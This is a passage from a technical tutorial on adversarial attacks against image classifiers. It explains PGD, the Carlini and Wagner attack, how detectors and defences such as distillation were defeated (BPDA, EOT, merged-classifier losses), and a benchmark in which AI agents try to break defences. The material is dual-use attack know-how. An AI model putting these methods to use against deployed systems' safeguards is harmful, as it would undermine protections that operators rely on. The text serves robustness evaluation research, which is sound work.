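For example, the change (0.3, 0.4) has a length of 0.5. With a budget of 0.25, the L2 projection halves it to (0.15, 0.20), which keeps its direction. The L∞ projection gives (0.25, 0.25). The L2 formula doesn't enforce the pixel range, so the attack must also clip the result to between 0 and 1. Clipping can only bring a pixel closer to its original value, so the image stays within budget, although it may not be the nearest valid image.

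For an L0 budget of k pixels in a greyscale image, the projection keeps the k largest changes and resets the others to zero.

### When several steps beat one

In the earlier example on the toy classifier, with ε = 0.16 and steps of 0.05 from the original image, the loss rises as follows:

| Step | Image | Cross-entropy loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0.60, 0.30) | 0.44 |
| 1 | (0.55, 0.35) | 0.51 |
| 2 | (0.50, 0.40) | 0.60 |
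| 3 | (0.45, 0.45) | 0.69 |
| 4 | (0.44, 0.46) | 0.71 |

Several steps reach the same point that FGSM reaches in one step. This is because the model is linear and has two classes, so each slope has the same sign everywhere.

When the loss is curved, several small steps can do better than one full step. Suppose the attacker controls one number, δ, with a budget of 1, and the loss is δ − δ². The slope is 1 − 2δ, which is positive at the start, where δ = 0. One full step goes to δ = 1, where the loss is 1 − 1 = 0, no better than before the attack. Five steps of 0.1 go to δ = 0.5, where the slope is zero and the loss reaches its maximum of 0.25.

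The step size still matters in this example. With steps of 0.2, the attack moves to 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, then keeps alternating between 0.4 and 0.6, where the loss is 0.24. A sign step doesn't shrink as the slope flattens, so an attack with a fixed step size can keep stepping past a maximum without reaching it. Many implementations therefore reduce the step size as the attack proceeds.

### Random starts and restarts

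Mądry and colleagues choose the starting point uniformly at random from the L∞ box around the original image. An evaluator can repeat the attack from other random points and keep the most damaging result. In Gowal and colleagues' general procedure, the attack compares every intermediate image with the best so far and can stop once it finds a misclassified one.

In the two-class toy model, projected gradient descent ends at the same corner from any start, but with a third class the endpoint can depend on the start, even when the model is linear. Gowal and colleagues show this with a one-dimensional classifier. In a version with specific numbers, δ can vary from −1 to 1 and class 1 is correct. Class 2's logit trails class 1's by 0.6 − 0.5δ, and class 3's trails it by 0.9 + δ. Class 2 can never catch up in this range, but class 3 takes the lead when δ falls below −0.9.

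At δ = 0, class 2 is the closer rival, so an attack that starts there and targets the margin between the correct class and its closest rival moves δ up to 1, where the label is still correct. Only a start below −0.2 leads towards class 3. A random start has a 40% chance of falling in that range, and the chance that at least one succeeds rises to 64% with two starts and about 92% with five.

To see how often this happens, Gowal and colleagues drew random linear classifiers a million times and attacked the inputs where a successful change existed. With three classes and two restarts, ordinary PGD succeeded 96.16% of the time. When only one wrong class could be reached, the rate was 92.39%. Their alternative, MultiTargeted, gives each restart a different wrong class and raises that class's logit relative to the correct one. On a linear model, it always succeeds if it has at least one restart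 for each wrong class.

Many random restarts can also repeat one result, because different starting images may produce nearly identical logits, as *Alternating Objectives Generates Stronger PGD-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2022) describes. Tashiro, Song and Ermon (2020) address this with output diversified initialization, which takes a few steps to push the logits in a random direction before the attack begins.

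### Choosing the number and size of steps

Mądry and colleagues tested these choices on an MNIST network that they had made more robust by training it on adversarial examples (adversarial training). The budget was 0.3 and each PGD step was 0.01. The table lists how many gradients each attack computes per image if it doesn't stop early.

| Attack | Gradients per image | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
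| FGSM | 1 | 95.6% |
| PGD, 40 steps, 1 start | 40 | 93.2% |
| PGD, 100 steps, 1 start | 100 | 91.8% |
| PGD, 40 steps, 20 starts | 800 | 90.4% |
| PGD, 100 steps, 20 starts | 2,000 | 89.3% |

The network is the same in every row, so "accuracy under PGD" means little without the number of steps and starts.

"Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks" let each CIFAR-10 pixel value change by up to 8 levels out of 255 in either direction, and trained its model against an attack that takes seven steps of 2 levels. Seven steps cover 14 levels, but the allowed range is up to 16 levels wide, so a pixel that starts at one end may be unable to reach the other. The model's accuracy was 50.0% against the seven-step attack and 45.8% against a 20-step attack. The paper reports that other settings didn't lower accuracy much further.

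A common default is to take sign steps on the cross-entropy loss, with a fixed step size of about ε/10. Gowal and colleagues found that this was never the best choice for any dataset or model they had tested over the previous year. They usually start tuning with the margin loss, the Adam optimiser and a step size of 0.1, which they reduce tenfold halfway through the run and again three quarters of the way through. They suggest tuning with a single start, then using the remaining computing time for restarts.

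Carlini and Wagner warned that clipping can disrupt optimisers such as Adam. Gowal and colleagues nevertheless found that Adam gave the most consistent results and was less sensitive to the step size. Using only the sign of the gradient worked better in some cases, such as on networks whose activation functions flatten out.

Tuning an attack can matter as much as switching to a new one. One CIFAR-10 network, trained with a method called TRADES, had a reported accuracy of 56.53% under 1,000 sign steps. Gowal and colleagues reduced this to 54.05% with a tuned attack that also used 1,000 steps, split into 20 starts of 50 steps each.

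### Two confusing names

Carlini and Wagner use "projected gradient descent" for a method that clips only to the valid pixel range and has no budget ε. In Chan's notes, the name refers to a method that limits each step relative to the current image and then clips only to the pixel range. Read literally, that rule lets the total change grow with every step.

In the tables of Mądry and colleagues, "CW" means PGD on Carlini and Wagner's margin loss, within the same budget as the other attacks. Unlike the original Carlini and Wagner attack, it doesn't search for c or for the smallest change. "CW+" is the same attack as "CW" with the confidence parameter κ set to 50. On the MNIST network, accuracy was 94.0% under CW and 93.9% under CW+, compared with 93.2% under PGD on cross-entropy with the same 40 steps and one start. These figures compare two loss functions, so they don't show that PGD is stronger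 than the original attack.

### The shape of the loss surface

PGD can stop at a local maximum, and the loss of a deep network has many. Mądry and colleagues studied how much the outcome depends on which one the attack finds, using normally and adversarially trained networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10 with cross-entropy loss.

They first tracked 20 runs from random points around the same image. The loss rose fairly consistently and levelled off after a few steps. The runs followed similar curves and ended at similar values, especially on CIFAR-10.

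They then chose five images from each dataset and ran PGD from 100,000 random starts around each one, continuing until the loss stopped rising. For each image and network, the final losses formed a narrow cluster with no extreme outliers. The final losses were much lower for the adversarially trained networks.

The runs found more than one maximum. The maxima were about as far apart as two random points in the box would be, and the angles between them were close to 90 degrees. Along a straight line from one maximum to another, the loss dipped in the middle but stayed well above the loss at a random point. Some of the successful changes pointed against the gradient at the original image, so a single gradient step from that image would have moved away from them.

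### Can another gradient attack do much better?

Mądry and colleagues conjectured from these results that an attack using only the gradients of the loss with respect to the input won't find much higher maxima than PGD does. They call such attacks first-order because they use first derivatives. If the conjecture holds, a network that withstands PGD should withstand all first-order attacks, which is a large part of the case for training against PGD. They compare this with modern cryptography, where a system has to resist any attacker with limited computing power rather than every conceivable attacker.

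The experiments are good evidence that the random start rarely changes the final loss by much, but weaker evidence about other first-order attacks, because every run used PGD. All 100,000 runs could have missed a region that PGD seldom enters. Mądry and colleagues accept that isolated, much higher maxima may exist, but argue that first-order methods would have trouble finding them.

Inputs with similar losses can also get different labels. Suppose a network gives three classes probabilities of 0.40, 0.30 and 0.30, and the first class is correct. The label is right and the cross-entropy is 0.92. With probabilities of 0.45, 0.50 and 0.05, the label is wrong, yet the cross-entropy is lower, at 0.80. Small differences between maxima can therefore decide whether an attack succeeds, which helps explain why restarts lowered accuracy on MNIST even though the losses were so close.

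Mądry and colleagues also invited others to attack their networks. The public contest *mnist challenge* (2017) used an adversarially trained network, a budget of 0.3 and all 10,000 MNIST test images. Some of the results for attackers with full access were:

| Attack | Accuracy | Date |
|---|---|---|
| PGD, 100 steps, 1 start | 92.52% | November 2017 |
| PGD, 100 steps, 50 starts | 89.62% | November 2017 |
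| MultiTargeted | 88.36% | August 2019 |
| Square Attack | 88.25% | January 2020 |
| PGD with output diversified initialization | 88.13% | February 2020 |
| Guided Local Attack | 88.00% | August 2021 |

With 49 added restarts, plain PGD fooled the network on 290 more images. New attacks developed over nearly four years fooled it on another 162. Square Attack, which searches by random trial without gradients, also beat the original PGD entries, so those PGD runs had missed better points.

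More computation closed most of that gap. Gowal and colleagues reduced the accuracy to 88.21% with tuned PGD, using 1,000 steps and 1,800 restarts. This result fits the conjecture, but it took up to 1.8 million gradients per image. *Towards Sharper First-Order Adversary with Quantized Gradients* (2020) states the conjecture as fact, saying that a network trained with PGD is robust to any first-order attack. Its own first-order attack reduced the contest network's accuracy to 88.32%, lower than PGD did with 50 restarts.

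On CIFAR-10, extra restarts did less to help PGD catch up. Gowal and colleagues ran PGD and MultiTargeted with the same number of gradients, 180,000 per image. PGD reduced the accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' network to 44.51%, and MultiTargeted reduced it to 44.05%. On the TRADES network, accuracy fell to 53.70% and 53.07%, respectively. PGD stopped improving as restarts were added, and MultiTargeted with one restart per class did better than PGD with hundreds. Gowal and colleagues attribute this to the networks being nearly linear around each image, which gives MultiTargeted an advantage. The MNIST network was less linear, and PGD did slightly better there.

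Even small differences between attacks can change which model looks best. Gowal and colleagues tested two ImageNet networks, one of which had extra layers meant to remove noise from its internal features. That network looked more robust under ordinary PGD, but the two looked about equally robust under MultiTargeted.

MultiTargeted changes both the loss and the search, so a stricter test would keep the loss fixed. *Diversified Adversarial Attacks based on Conjugate Gradient Method* (Yamamura, Sato and colleagues, 2022) does this by comparing Auto Conjugate Gradient with Auto-PGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size, using the margin loss for both. Auto Conjugate Gradient combines the current gradient with the previous search direction, which makes it move farther and switch between wrong classes more often.

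With five restarts each, the new attack had a higher success rate than Auto-PGD on 63 of 64 robust models. On 16 of the 17 CIFAR-100 models, its success rate was between 0.22 and 1.01 percentage points higher, and on the other it was 0.21 points lower. A single run of the new attack matched or beat five runs of Auto-PGD on about three quarters of the models, and both attacks took almost the same time per step. Auto-PGD's success rate levelled off early, while the new attack's was still improving at the end of its 100 steps.

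These results contradict the idea that PGD is the best possible first-order attack. Whether they contradict the conjecture depends on what counts as "much better", which Mądry and colleagues didn't define. A gain of half a point is small for someone judging whether a model is safe to use, but it can be larger than the difference between two competing defences.

Larger gaps do occur. Tashiro and colleagues report that their starting method reduced the accuracy of recently proposed defences by 1 to 17%, across several datasets and both the L2 and L∞ norms. RobustBench, a public leaderboard of robust models, includes examples of both small and large gaps. Adding MultiTargeted to the standard set of attacks lowered one CIFAR-10 model's accuracy only from 66.58% to 66.56%. Another model's accuracy fell from 72.08% to 68.94% when evaluators ran Auto-PGD with substitute gradients, because ordinary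 backpropagation didn't supply useful ones.

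## Why did many defences look strong until the attack was changed?

An attack that follows the gradient can fail because the model has no adversarial examples within the budget, or because the gradient doesn't lead to them. Accuracy alone doesn't show which happened. In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) count more than thirty peer-reviewed defences that later analysis showed to be ineffective. They name useless gradients as the most common reason for mistaken claims of robustness.

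### Defensive distillation

An early case was defensive distillation, which Papernot and colleagues, the developers of JSMA, proposed as a way to protect any classifier. It divides every logit by a constant T, the temperature, before applying the softmax:

softmax(Z, T)i = e^(Zi/T) / Σj e^(Zj/T).

A high temperature makes the probabilities more even. The method has four steps:

1. Train a first network, the teacher, at temperature T.
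2. Run the teacher on every training image at the same temperature and record its probabilities. These "soft labels" might give a handwritten seven an 80% chance of being a 7 and a 20% chance of being a 1.
3. Train a second network of the same shape on the soft labels, again at temperature T.
4. Use the second network with the temperature set to 1.

The idea was that training a network on soft labels would reduce overfitting, which might make adversarial examples possible. In the first results, the success rate of existing attacks fell from 95% to 0.5%. On MNIST, it fell with each rise in temperature, from 91% at T = 1 to 24% at T = 5 and 0.5% at T = 100.

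Carlini and Wagner traced the fall to the size of the logits. At T = 100, the toy classifier's logits of 1.2 and 0.6 would give class 1 a probability of only 0.5015. The logits would have to grow to 120 and 60 to bring it back to 0.65. Training a real network at a high temperature also makes its logits grow, and step 4 then removes the division that offset their size. Carlini and Wagner summed the absolute values of each image's logits and found an average of 5.8 for an ordinary network and 482 for one distilled at T = 100. The increase is about 83-fold, close to the 100-fold increase that their explanation predicts.

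Large logits make the cross-entropy gradient vanish. In the toy classifier, this gradient is the slope of the logits multiplied by the probability of the wrong class. That probability is 0.35 when class 1 leads by 0.6, and about 10⁻²⁶ when it leads by 60. A 32-bit floating-point number holds only about seven significant digits, so at a lead of 60 the probability of the correct class rounds to exactly 1, and a program that subtracts it from 1 gets zero. Once the lead passes about 104, even a program that computes the wrong class's probability directly gets zero. Sign steps ignore the gradient's size, but they can't change the input when the gradient is exactly zero.

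The enlarged toy classifier has the same adversarial examples as the original, and its label still changes once each pixel has changed by 0.15. An attack with the margin loss finds that point easily because the loss uses the logits directly. The loss is now 100 times steeper, so the smallest c that works falls from 0.15 to 0.0015.

L-BFGS, DeepFool and the version of JSMA that uses probabilities failed on distilled networks because the gradient had vanished. Dividing the logits by T before the softmax made L-BFGS work again. The version of JSMA that uses logits failed because it gives every logit equal importance. It rejects a pixel that would raise the target's logit by 10 if the same pixel would raise the logit of a very unlikely class by 15. Larger logits make this flaw worse. FGSM still failed after the logits were divided by T, and Carlini and Wagner say they can't explain why.

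Their own attacks succeeded on every image. The table gives the mean change needed to reach a randomly chosen wrong class.

| Norm | MNIST, ordinary | MNIST, distilled | CIFAR-10, ordinary | CIFAR-10, distilled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | 16 | 19 | 13 | 15 |
| L2 | 1.76 | 2.2 | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| L∞ | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.013 | 0.023 |

Carlini and Wagner conclude that distillation adds almost no value. This slightly understates its effect on CIFAR-10, where the L2 and L∞ changes needed for an attack grew by about 80%, but the larger L∞ change of 0.023 is still only about six levels out of 255. On MNIST, the distillation temperature had no effect on the distance their L2 attack needed (the correlation was −0.05). Raising the temperature only made the older attacks fail more often.

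Transferring high-confidence examples, which worked at κ = 40, is a second way to break a distilled network, and it doesn't use the network's gradients. Carlini and Wagner argue that every defence should have to pass such a transfer test.

### Ten ways to detect an attack

A network that can't classify adversarial examples correctly might still be able to recognise and reject them. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) tested ten detection methods from seven papers. They used their L2 attack, assuming first that the attacker doesn't know about the detector and then that the attacker knows it completely.

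Even against the unaware attacker, six of the ten detectors did much worse than their designers had believed. Metzen and colleagues trained a detector on the inner layers of a CIFAR-10 classifier that caught 99% of the examples produced by FGSM and JSMA. The best version that Carlini and Wagner could train caught 81% of examples from the stronger attack, but also rejected 28% of ordinary images. Carlini and Wagner recommend reporting how many attacks a detector catches when it wrongly rejects only 1% of ordinary images, since even a useless detector can have a high detection rate.

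Several other detectors did well until the attacker took them into account. These are the MNIST results for five of them:

| Method | Result against an unaware attacker | Mean L2 change for an aware attacker |
|---|---|---|
| No detector | – | 2.05 |
| Extra "adversarial" class in the classifier | 98.5% detected | 2.26 |
| Separate detector network | 98% detected | 2.31 |
| Kernel density | detects the attack | 3.81 |
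| Dropout | 75% detected | 3.68 |
| Blurring the image first | 80% no longer misclassified | no increase |

The main difficulty for the aware attacker is to find a loss that covers both the classifier and the detector. For the separate detector network, Carlini and Wagner merged the two into one imaginary classifier with an extra class, "adversarial", whose logit is

(D(x) + 1) · max Z(x).

D(x) is the detector's score, which is positive when it flags the image, and max Z(x) is the classifier's largest logit. Assuming that logit is positive, a score of 0.5 gives the extra class a logit 1.5 times as large, so the merged classifier chooses the extra class. A score of −0.5 gives it a logit half as large, so the merged classifier chooses one of the original classes. An image that the merged classifier assigns to the target class therefore fools the original classifier and also passes the detector.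 The ordinary attack succeeded every time when run on the merged classifier.

Carlini and Wagner needed two attempts to beat the dropout detector. This detector runs the classifier about 30 times, switching off a different random set of neurons each time, and flags the image if the outputs disagree. The merged-classifier attack failed, with the detector still catching 60% of its examples. If they had stopped there, dropout would have looked like a fairly good defence. But the detector measures disagreement between probabilities rather than logits, so no single value of c suited the whole search. The same problem had ruled out probability-based objectives in their earlier work. They switched to the average of the margin loss over several fixed random settings of the network, reasoning that an image that fools all of them will rarely cause disagreement. This attack succeeded 98% of the time.

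Dropout nevertheless made attacks harder. The change needed on CIFAR-10 grew fivefold, to 1.1, though people still couldn't see it. Carlini and Wagner called it the only one of the ten defences they didn't break completely, and they saw randomness as the most promising direction for later work.

Some detectors relied on quirks of a particular dataset. Hendrycks and Gimpel found that adversarial MNIST digits differ from real ones in their last principal components, the directions in which ordinary images vary least. Carlini and Wagner traced this difference to the borders of the images, where almost all pixels in real MNIST digits are black and attacks leave faint marks. The difference disappeared on CIFAR-10, whose images have no such border. Kernel density estimation checks whether an image's internal features resemble those of training images in the same class. It was the most effective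 method on MNIST but useless on CIFAR-10, where 80% of adversarial examples scored as more typical than the original images.

Keeping the detector's weights secret didn't help much either. Carlini and Wagner gave the attacker half of the training data to build a substitute for the network with the extra class. Adversarial examples made on the substitute fooled the real network 98% of the time, with changes only 4% larger than those needed for examples to transfer between unprotected networks.

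### How a defence can hide its gradient

A model shows gradient masking when its gradients don't help an attack find adversarial examples, even though such examples still exist. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) studied a form of gradient masking that results directly from a defence's design, and found three causes.

Shattered gradients are missing or wrong because a defence includes a step with no useful gradient, such as rounding, or because its arithmetic is unstable. Stochastic gradients come from defences that act at random, so the gradient from one run may not suit the next. Vanishing or exploding gradients occur when a defence runs a network many times in a row, feeding each output back in as the next input. Backpropagation through such a long chain can make the gradients extremely small or extremely large.

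Suppose a defence for the toy classifier rounds each pixel to the nearest tenth before classification. At the image (0.6, 0.3), a tiny change to either pixel doesn't affect the rounded values, so the gradient is zero and PGD starting from this image never moves.

To attack such a defence, Athalye and colleagues run it unchanged in the forward pass, but replace the step that blocks the gradient with a similar, smooth function in the backward pass. They call this Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA). Rounding barely changes an image, so the smooth function can be the identity, which returns its input unchanged. The toy gradient is then (−0.71, +0.71), as it was without the defence. With ε = 0.16, one sign step leads to (0.44, 0.46), which the defence rounds to (0.4, 0.5), and the model gives the wrong label.

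The gradient is slightly inaccurate, so BPDA often needs more steps than an ordinary attack. BPDA uses the smooth function only on the backward pass. When Athalye and colleagues also used it on the forward pass, the attack was many times weaker against one defence and failed completely against another, because it was then attacking a different model.

For randomised defences, the remedy is to average. If t is a random transformation of the image, the attacker draws k of them and follows

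(1/k) · Σj ∇x L(tj(x), y).

This method, Expectation over Transformation (EOT), estimates the gradient of the average loss. Suppose the slope for one pixel is +3 in half of all runs and −2 in the other half. The average slope is +0.5, so the attack should brighten the pixel, but a single run gives the wrong sign half the time. The average of 100 runs has the right sign about 97% of the time.

A third technique deals with defences that clean an image by running a long search for a natural-looking version to replace it. The attacker describes the image by new variables, chosen so that the cleaning step would leave the image unchanged, and so avoids differentiating through the search. The tanh change of variables in the Carlini and Wagner attack similarly builds a constraint into the description of the image.

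### Nine defences from one conference

Athalye and colleagues tried these techniques on all nine papers accepted at ICLR 2018, a machine learning conference, that argued for robustness against whitebox attacks without a mathematical proof. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients. The attacks broke six of those completely and one partly, within the budgets that the designers had chosen. Datasets and budgets differ between the rows, so the figures can't be used to rank the defences.

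| Defence | Cause of the useless gradient | Accuracy under the new attack |
|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | shattered | 0% |
| Input transformations, such as JPEG compression | shattered, in part random | 0% |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality (a detector) | shattered | 5% |
| Stochastic activation pruning | random | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | random | 0% |
| PixelDefend | vanishing | 9% |
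| Defense-GAN | vanishing | 55% |
| Adversarial training (Mądry and colleagues) | none found | 47% |
| Cascade adversarial training | none found | 15% |

Thermometer encoding replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros, so that on a ten-level scale 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Its designers reported 50% accuracy on CIFAR-10, or 80% with adversarial training. BPDA reduced these figures to 0% and 30%. Adversarial training alone gave about 50%, so adding the encoding weakened the network. The network had been trained only on examples that a weak attack could find, and it had no protection against examples from stronger attacks.

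The designers of random resizing had considered an attack over many random choices but dismissed it as computationally impossible. EOT, an attack of this kind, reduced the classifier's accuracy from 32.8% to zero, even when Athalye and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the classifier was wrong in all ten trials.

Defense-GAN held up best of the seven. It uses an image generator to replace each MNIST digit with the nearest one the generator can produce. Athalye and colleagues found adversarial digits that the generator could produce exactly. These would defeat the defence if its search for the nearest digit were perfect, but the real search is imperfect and often altered them. A second attack, which used BPDA, succeeded 45% of the time.

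The attacks couldn't lower the accuracy of the two defences in the last rows below what the designers had reported. For one of these defences, cascade adversarial training, the designers had already reported only 16% accuracy under the Carlini and Wagner attack.

### Warning signs

Designers often mask gradients without meaning to. Athalye and colleagues list five results that should make an evaluator suspicious:

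- A single gradient step fools the model more often than many steps do.
- Blackbox attacks do better than whitebox ones.
- An attack with no limit on the size of the change still fails on some images.
- Random sampling finds adversarial examples where the gradient attack finds none.
- A larger budget doesn't bring more successes.

Each of these signs means that the attack has missed adversarial examples. For example, an attacker with an unlimited budget can replace the whole image, so a success rate below 100% must come from a flaw in the attack. The toy classifier with rounding shows the last three signs. PGD from the original image fails at any budget, yet with a budget of 0.3, about 9% of randomly chosen points in the allowed box are misclassified.

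Some of the ICLR papers already contained such signs. "Thermometer Encoding: One Hot Way To Resist Adversarial Examples" had reported 80% accuracy against its own whitebox attack but only 67% against adversarial examples transferred from another network.

Athalye and colleagues warned that the list might not cover every case, but other researchers began to treat it as a test that a defence could pass. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues object to this practice in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (2022). They studied defences that inject random noise into the network, and argue that masked gradients can be the main source of apparent robustness without producing the five signs. Finding one of the signs is therefore good evidence that a defence was poorly tested, but finding none is only weak evidence that it was tested well.

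### Attacks made for one defence

An adaptive attack is one that the evaluator designs against a particular defence after the defence is final. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, by Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), reports that the share of defence papers including such an attack rose from almost none in 2017 to about a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. To find out whether the newer defences were stronger, they chose thirteen from leading conferences to cover a range of ideas. For almost all of these, the designers had already tried an adaptive attack.

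Tramèr and colleagues substantially lowered the accuracy of all thirteen defences, in most cases to that of a model with no defence. They sent their results to the designers of each defence. One group didn't reply, and the rest agreed that the attacks worked.

Breaking these defences required no new techniques. Their designers had often tested them with an attack that broke an earlier defence, without considering how their own differed, or had built attacks that were too complicated to debug. The successful attacks were consistently simpler and stayed as close as possible to ordinary gradient descent with a suitable loss. When a defence had many parts, attacking one or two of them was often enough.

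The choice of loss mattered most. A loss can be hard to optimise, as cross-entropy is on a distilled network. Tramèr and colleagues found a deeper fault in several evaluations. A higher loss didn't mean a more successful attack, so even a perfect optimiser would have failed. Cross-entropy has this fault when there are three or more classes, because a correctly classified image can have a higher loss than a misclassified one.

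Sometimes the gradient isn't worth repairing. One of the thirteen defences, k-winners-take-all, keeps only the k largest outputs in each layer and sets the rest to zero. Small changes to the image then cause large jumps in the network's output. The designers intended this because the jumps ruin the gradient. Against some defences of this kind, a blackbox attack that only compares the model's scores for nearby images can optimise the loss better than a whitebox attack that follows the gradient.

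No single attack would have broken all thirteen defences. Tramèr and colleagues conclude that adaptive attacks can't be automated and always need tuning to each defence.

### Can AI agents break defences?

*AutoAdvExBench* tests that conclusion in practice. The benchmark gives an AI agent a defence's code and 1,000 images, and the agent must produce adversarial examples within a standard budget. To build it, Carlini and colleagues started from more than 600,000 papers, selected 211 diverse defences with public code, and got the code from 46 papers to run, which gave 51 implementations. They added 24 real defences from a self-study course, whose creators had rewritten the code to be easy to read. An agent breaks a defence if it cuts the defence's accuracy to less than half its accuracy on unaltered images.

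In the first version, from March 2025, an agent based on the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 18 of the 24 course exercises but only 6 of the 51 research implementations. Claude 3.7 Sonnet broke 13 and 11. The agents worked through four stages, and the results for Claude 3.7 Sonnet on the research code show where they got stuck:

| Stage | Implementations completed, out of 51 |
|---|---|
| Run the defence on an image | 31 |
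| Make it differentiable | 22 |
| Carry out a useful FGSM step | 13 |
| Succeed with an iterated attack | 11 |

Much of the difficulty was ordinary programming. No model broke any of the 16 implementations that used an old version of the TensorFlow library, because the agents kept calling functions that didn't exist in it. Masked gradients were the other obstacle. One agent wrapped an entire non-differentiable defence in a block and wrote a gradient for it that returned the sum of the pixels. This has the form of BPDA, but the substitute gradient was unrelated to the defence. When an iterated attack failed because of obfuscated gradients, the agent never found the right fix. Giving the agents the published paper that had already broken the defence didn't improve their success rate much.

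A later version of *AutoAdvExBench*, for a 2025 conference, reports that the best combination of agents, using the models of that time, broke 87% of the exercises and 37% of the research defences. These results are consistent with the finding that no fixed attack suffices, since an agent writes new code for each defence, but they suggest that a person needn't always do the tuning. A success on the benchmark isn't conclusive evidence against a defence, because Carlini and colleagues may have simplified some of the defences or run them with poor settings.

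Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) write in *Position*, a paper for the 2026 ICML conference, that robustness to small norm-bounded changes remains largely unsolved after a decade of work, and that many evaluations still lack rigour. They argue that safeguards for language models are even harder to evaluate, because attackers face no agreed limit and success is often a matter of judgement.

### Is an adaptive attack a fair test?

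The designer of a defence can object that adaptive attacks are not a fixed standard, because the result depends on the skill and patience of whoever runs the test. Two defences tested with different attacks can't be compared, and the designer never knows when the testing is complete.

A defence has to meet the claim its designer makes for it, whatever attack is used. Athalye and colleagues ask designers to state the accuracy, the norm, the budget and what the attacker knows, as in "90% accuracy when no pixel changes by more than 0.031 and the attacker has full access". This claim covers every attack within those limits, so one successful attack refutes it, however the attacker found the altered images. Anyone can check the refutation by measuring the images and running the model on them. Limiting the attacker's computing time does not help the designer either, because, as Athalye and colleagues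 say, a model is no more robust if its adversarial examples take ten seconds to find instead of one.

The force of the objection depends on the purpose of the test. In their 2019 guide, Carlini and colleagues list several reasons to measure robustness. One is to protect a system from a real adversary, who will study the defence and won't keep to an agreed list of attacks. Another is to track how far machine learning falls short of human perception. A fixed test is useful for this, because progress is hard to see if the measure changes with every paper.

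Accuracy under an adaptive attack is only an upper bound on robust accuracy, and the bound is loose if the evaluator gave up early. One defence may therefore score higher than another only because it was attacked less thoroughly. Evaluators can reduce this problem by running the same standard attacks, often AutoAttack, on every defence and adding an adaptive attack for each. Athalye and colleagues recommend combining the results image by image. If one attack succeeds on 50 of 100 images and another succeeds on the other 50, the accuracy to report is zero.

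## How do the two attacks compare, and what do evaluations use today?

The Carlini and Wagner attack looks for the smallest change to each image that makes the model fail, while PGD looks for any change within a chosen budget ε that does so.

| | Carlini and Wagner (L2) | PGD |
|---|---|---|
| Result for each image | a distance | success or failure at ε |
| Usual loss | margin loss | cross-entropy |
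| Gradients per image | up to 90,000 | 7 to 2,000 in the tests above |
| Settings that can spoil it | c, learning rate, iterations | step size, steps, restarts |
| Effect of a poor search | distances too large | accuracy too high |
| Use in training | too slow | common |

### From distances to robust accuracy

Suppose a minimum-norm attack returns L2 distances of 0, 0.2, 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9 for five images. The 0 belongs to an image that the model misclassifies without any attack. These distances give the following robust accuracy at each budget:

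| ε | Images still correct | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 80% |
| 0.2 | 3 | 60% |
| 0.3 | 2 | 40% |
| 0.6 | 1 | 20% |
| 0.9 | 0 | 0% |

Accuracy is constant between these values, so at ε = 0.5 it is 40%.

Comparing two models at a single budget can be misleading, because their ranking may change with the budget. Suppose a second model has distances of 0, 0.4, 0.4, 0.45 and 0.45. Its robust accuracy is 80% at ε = 0.35 and 0% at ε = 0.5, while the first model's is 40% at both. In *Evaluating the Evaluators*, Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025) raise the same objection to comparing attacks at one budget, since an attack may do well at one ε and poorly at another.

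When accuracy is computed from the distances an attack finds, an attack that misses closer adversarial examples can overstate it. Rony and colleagues ran three minimum-norm attacks on Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained MNIST network and computed its accuracy at an L2 budget of 1.5. The accuracy was 93.1% under DeepFool, 73.0% under the Carlini and Wagner attack, and 69.9% under Rony and colleagues' own attack. Using the smallest of the three distances for each image lowered the accuracy to 67.3%.

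An evaluator can also get distances from PGD by searching over ε. *AttackBench* starts at an L∞ budget of 1/255, doubles it after each failure and halves it after each success. Once it has one budget that fails and one that succeeds, it tries midpoints, up to ten runs in all. On the toy classifier, budgets of 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 levels out of 255 fail, then 64, 48 and 40 succeed, and 36 fails. The search returns the smallest successful budget, 40/255 or about 0.157, compared with a true minimum of 0.15.

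### Cost, settings and training

The full Carlini and Wagner attack often uses far fewer gradients than its limit of 90,000 per image. Rony and colleagues measured an average of 36,009 on CIFAR-10 and 21,309 on ImageNet. Attacking 1,000 ImageNet images took more than 35 hours on one graphics card.

Shortening the Carlini and Wagner attack makes it unreliable. With 100 iterations and one fixed c, the attack reached the hardest target class for only 31.7% of MNIST images, compared with 100% for the full version. The best c on MNIST varied between images from 2⁻¹¹ to 2⁵, a factor of about 65,000, and adversarially trained networks often needed higher values. An evaluator who tunes c on an ordinary network and then keeps it fixed may therefore overestimate the robustness of a defended one.

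PGD's step size can cause similar trouble. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, found that with a fixed step size the loss levels off after a few iterations, so a long run can still be a weak attack. Very small steps keep the loss from levelling off but don't give better results.

The difference in computation between the attacks matters most in training. Mądry and colleagues used seven gradients per image on CIFAR-10, while the full Carlini and Wagner attack uses about 5,000 times as many. PGD also suits training better because it searches for the worst change within ε, and a network that has to withstand every such change should train on the worst one.

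### Either loss works with either search

The names of the two attacks each cover a loss and a search method, and the parts are interchangeable:

| Loss | Search with a distance penalty | Search with projection |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | L-BFGS attack | standard PGD |
| Margin loss | original Carlini and Wagner attack | PGD on the margin loss |

Mądry and colleagues report that their CIFAR-10 network had an accuracy of 45.8% after 20 steps of PGD on cross-entropy and 46.8% after 30 steps of PGD on the margin loss. Cross-entropy therefore gave a slightly stronger attack on this network, with fewer steps.

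The gap was much wider for transferred examples. Mądry and colleagues also attacked an independently trained copy of the network and tested the resulting examples on the original. The original's accuracy was 64.2% against examples from seven steps on cross-entropy and 78.7% against examples from 30 steps on the margin loss. A likely reason is that, with κ at zero, the margin loss produces examples that barely cross the copy's decision boundary.

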